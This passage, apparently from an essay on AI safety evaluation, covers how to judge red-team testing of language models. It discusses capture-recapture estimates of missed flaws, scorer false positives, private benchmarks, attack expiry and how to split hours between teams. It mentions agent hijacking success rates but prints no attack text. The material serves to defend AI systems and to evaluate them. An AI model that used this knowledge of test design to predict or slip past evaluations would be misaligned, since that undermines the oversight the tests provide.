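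The method assumes that test sessions resemble the system's later use, or differ from it in known ways. That is reasonable for an agent that might delete a database by accident, but not for attacks, because an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary users would never send and will send more of whatever works. Developers could use the bound to decide when they have tested enough for accidents, but not to show that a determined attacker would fail.

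### Whether the testers were independent

When two teams attack the same model, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in this way: they catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate, known as capture-recapture, is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers the two teams found and m is the number they have in common. Suppose team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 12 are the same. Team B found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, there are 100.

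Now suppose both teams start from the same attack library. They still find 40 and 30 flaws, but 24 are the same.

| | Separate methods | Shared library |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by team A | 40 | 40 |
| Flaws found by team B | 30 | 30 |
| Found by both | 12 | 24 |
| Different flaws found | 58 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 50 |
| Estimated still to find | 42 | 4 |

If the model has 100 flaws, the teams with the shared library have missed 54, but the estimated number missed is only 4, so the less thorough test would reassure the reviewer most.

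*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the method: independent sources, accurate matching, cases that are all equally easy to find, and a fixed population. In red teaming, this means that neither team influences the other, that they agree on when two attacks exploit the same flaw, that all flaws are equally easy to find, and that the developer doesn't change the model during the test. In practice, some flaws are almost always easier to find than others. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate even if the teams never speak to each other. A third team helps because two sources can't show whether they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason.

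Researchers have used capture-recapture for software inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). They disagree about how well it works with small teams. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999), El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 situations and preferred Chapman's version of the formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 97 and 50 in the invented case. Its median estimate ranged from correct to 93% too low, but using it still led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the usual practice of never reinspecting. The estimate is too rough to publish as a count of flaws, but a reviewer can still use it as a reason to continue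 testing.

There may also be no fixed total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computation that the supply of undiscovered software vulnerabilities is practically unlimited, and recommends relying more on fast repairs and resilient design. Successes in the Arena grew steadily, which fits this view, although many were variants of one another. A high estimate is a reason to continue testing, but a reviewer shouldn't accept a low one as a reason to stop.

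Two teams that use the same scorer could also record many of the same false flaws, which would increase the overlap and again make the testing look more complete. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that the simple pattern-matching scorers in most red-team software typically detect about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. At those rates, if 5% of attempts really succeed, only about 14% of the reported successes are real. Someone has to check the reported flaws by hand before anyone counts them.

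### What the remedies cost

Private test sets have the longest record. NIST has tested face recognition systems on data that vendors can't see since at least 2006, and often keeps the data secret even after publishing the results. Governments and the biometrics industry use the results widely, according to *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues. In AI safety testing, MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones in each language. Several suppliers wrote the prompts and MLCommons divided them into the two sets afterwards, which should make the sets about equally difficult.

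Keeping a test private stops outsiders from checking it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that the owner of a private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test measures and the evidence for that, as the College Board does for the SAT, the American college admissions test. For an attack library, this would mean publishing the attack classes, the number of families and the scoring rules, but not the attacks.

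Attacks also become less secret with use, since each test of a closed model can expose them to its developer. Retiring items after one or two tests helps, but somebody has to keep writing new ones, and scores from different years become hard to compare unless some items stay the same. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running the model and the test together in sealed hardware that neither side can look into, so items could last longer. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried an early version with UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five test questions, so the idea works on a very small scale but needs much more development before it can handle a current model.

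New competitions supply fresh attacks in larger numbers. CAISI recommends them for keeping security tests up to date, and Gray Swan planned its Arena as a quarterly series for the same reason. Organisers need money for prizes, rerunning successful attacks and recruiting new participants.

Neither of these remedies ensures that anyone looks for dangers missing from the list. That takes hours reserved for open-ended testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA's framework only 10% for its use of red-team findings, because it covered only risks the company had already specified. The review recommends open-ended red teaming, with a new risk assessment whenever testers find something unexpected. Skilled people may spend days finding nothing, though, and a manager under pressure can easily cut their hours. There seems to be no public evidence on what share of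 the budget works best.

Testers also need a way to tell whether they have found anything new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much each attack differs from known examples and public benchmarks, and how many different flaws its automated system finds per unit of time. Difference in wording is an imperfect measure of novelty because a thorough paraphrase of an old attack may look new.

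Separate teams cost more, but most of the benefit may come from the second one. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe a controlled experiment on code inspections in which two inspectors found significantly more flaws than one, while four found little more than two. The result suggests that a regulator with a limited budget should pay for a second independent team before enlarging the first, although inspecting code differs from attacking a model. The teams should have different judges and compare results only after both have finished.

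Expiry dates are the least tested remedy. No AI testing body appears to have published a rule for when an attack becomes too old to count. The nearest practice is regular replacement, as in LiveBench, a general test of language models that Young notes is updated monthly. A sensible rule would stop counting an attack as evidence of general robustness after a year, or sooner if the developer receives it. The attack should stay in use as a check that old flaws haven't returned. The main drawback is that a library could lose most of its value for measurement within a year if nobody paid for replacements.

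### Combining a common set with new attacks

CAISI's work on AgentDojo is a good model for combining shared attacks with new ones. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs in the shared benchmark and extending it, and added three types of harm it had not covered. They ran the existing attacks to get a baseline, then worked with UK AISI's testers to write new ones. They also published the improved software so others could repeat the tests that used the shared benchmark.

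A reviewer could ask for something similar from a developer with 120 hours of expert time. The division of hours here is invented:

| Work | Hours | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Run the common set and check a sample of verdicts by hand | 15 | Success rate for each family, and any old flaw that has returned |
| Team A writes new attacks | 40 | Each flaw and the hour A found it |
| Team B writes new attacks without seeing A's | 40 | Each flaw and the hour B found it |
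| Rerun the new attacks on tasks that neither team had used | 15 | Success rates for one try and for ten |
| Match the two teams' flaws | 10 | Overlap, and an estimate of what both missed |

Repeating an attack is worth the time. When CAISI attempted each of five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The developer should report the common and new results separately, because a combined average would depend mostly on how many old attacks the developer chose to run. A failure on the common set means a known flaw has not been fixed, and the developer should fix it before paying experts to look for others. If the model passes the common set but the two teams break it within hours, the reviewer should give the teams' results more weight. If neither team succeeds in 40 hours, that is much better evidence of strong safeguards than another thousand runs of the library,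 though an attacker with several months might still get through.

After the developer fixes the new flaws, the teams should test the fixes with attack variants they held back. They can then add the attacks to the shared library, recording each one's date and family. The next test should begin with new attacks from people who haven't seen the earlier ones.
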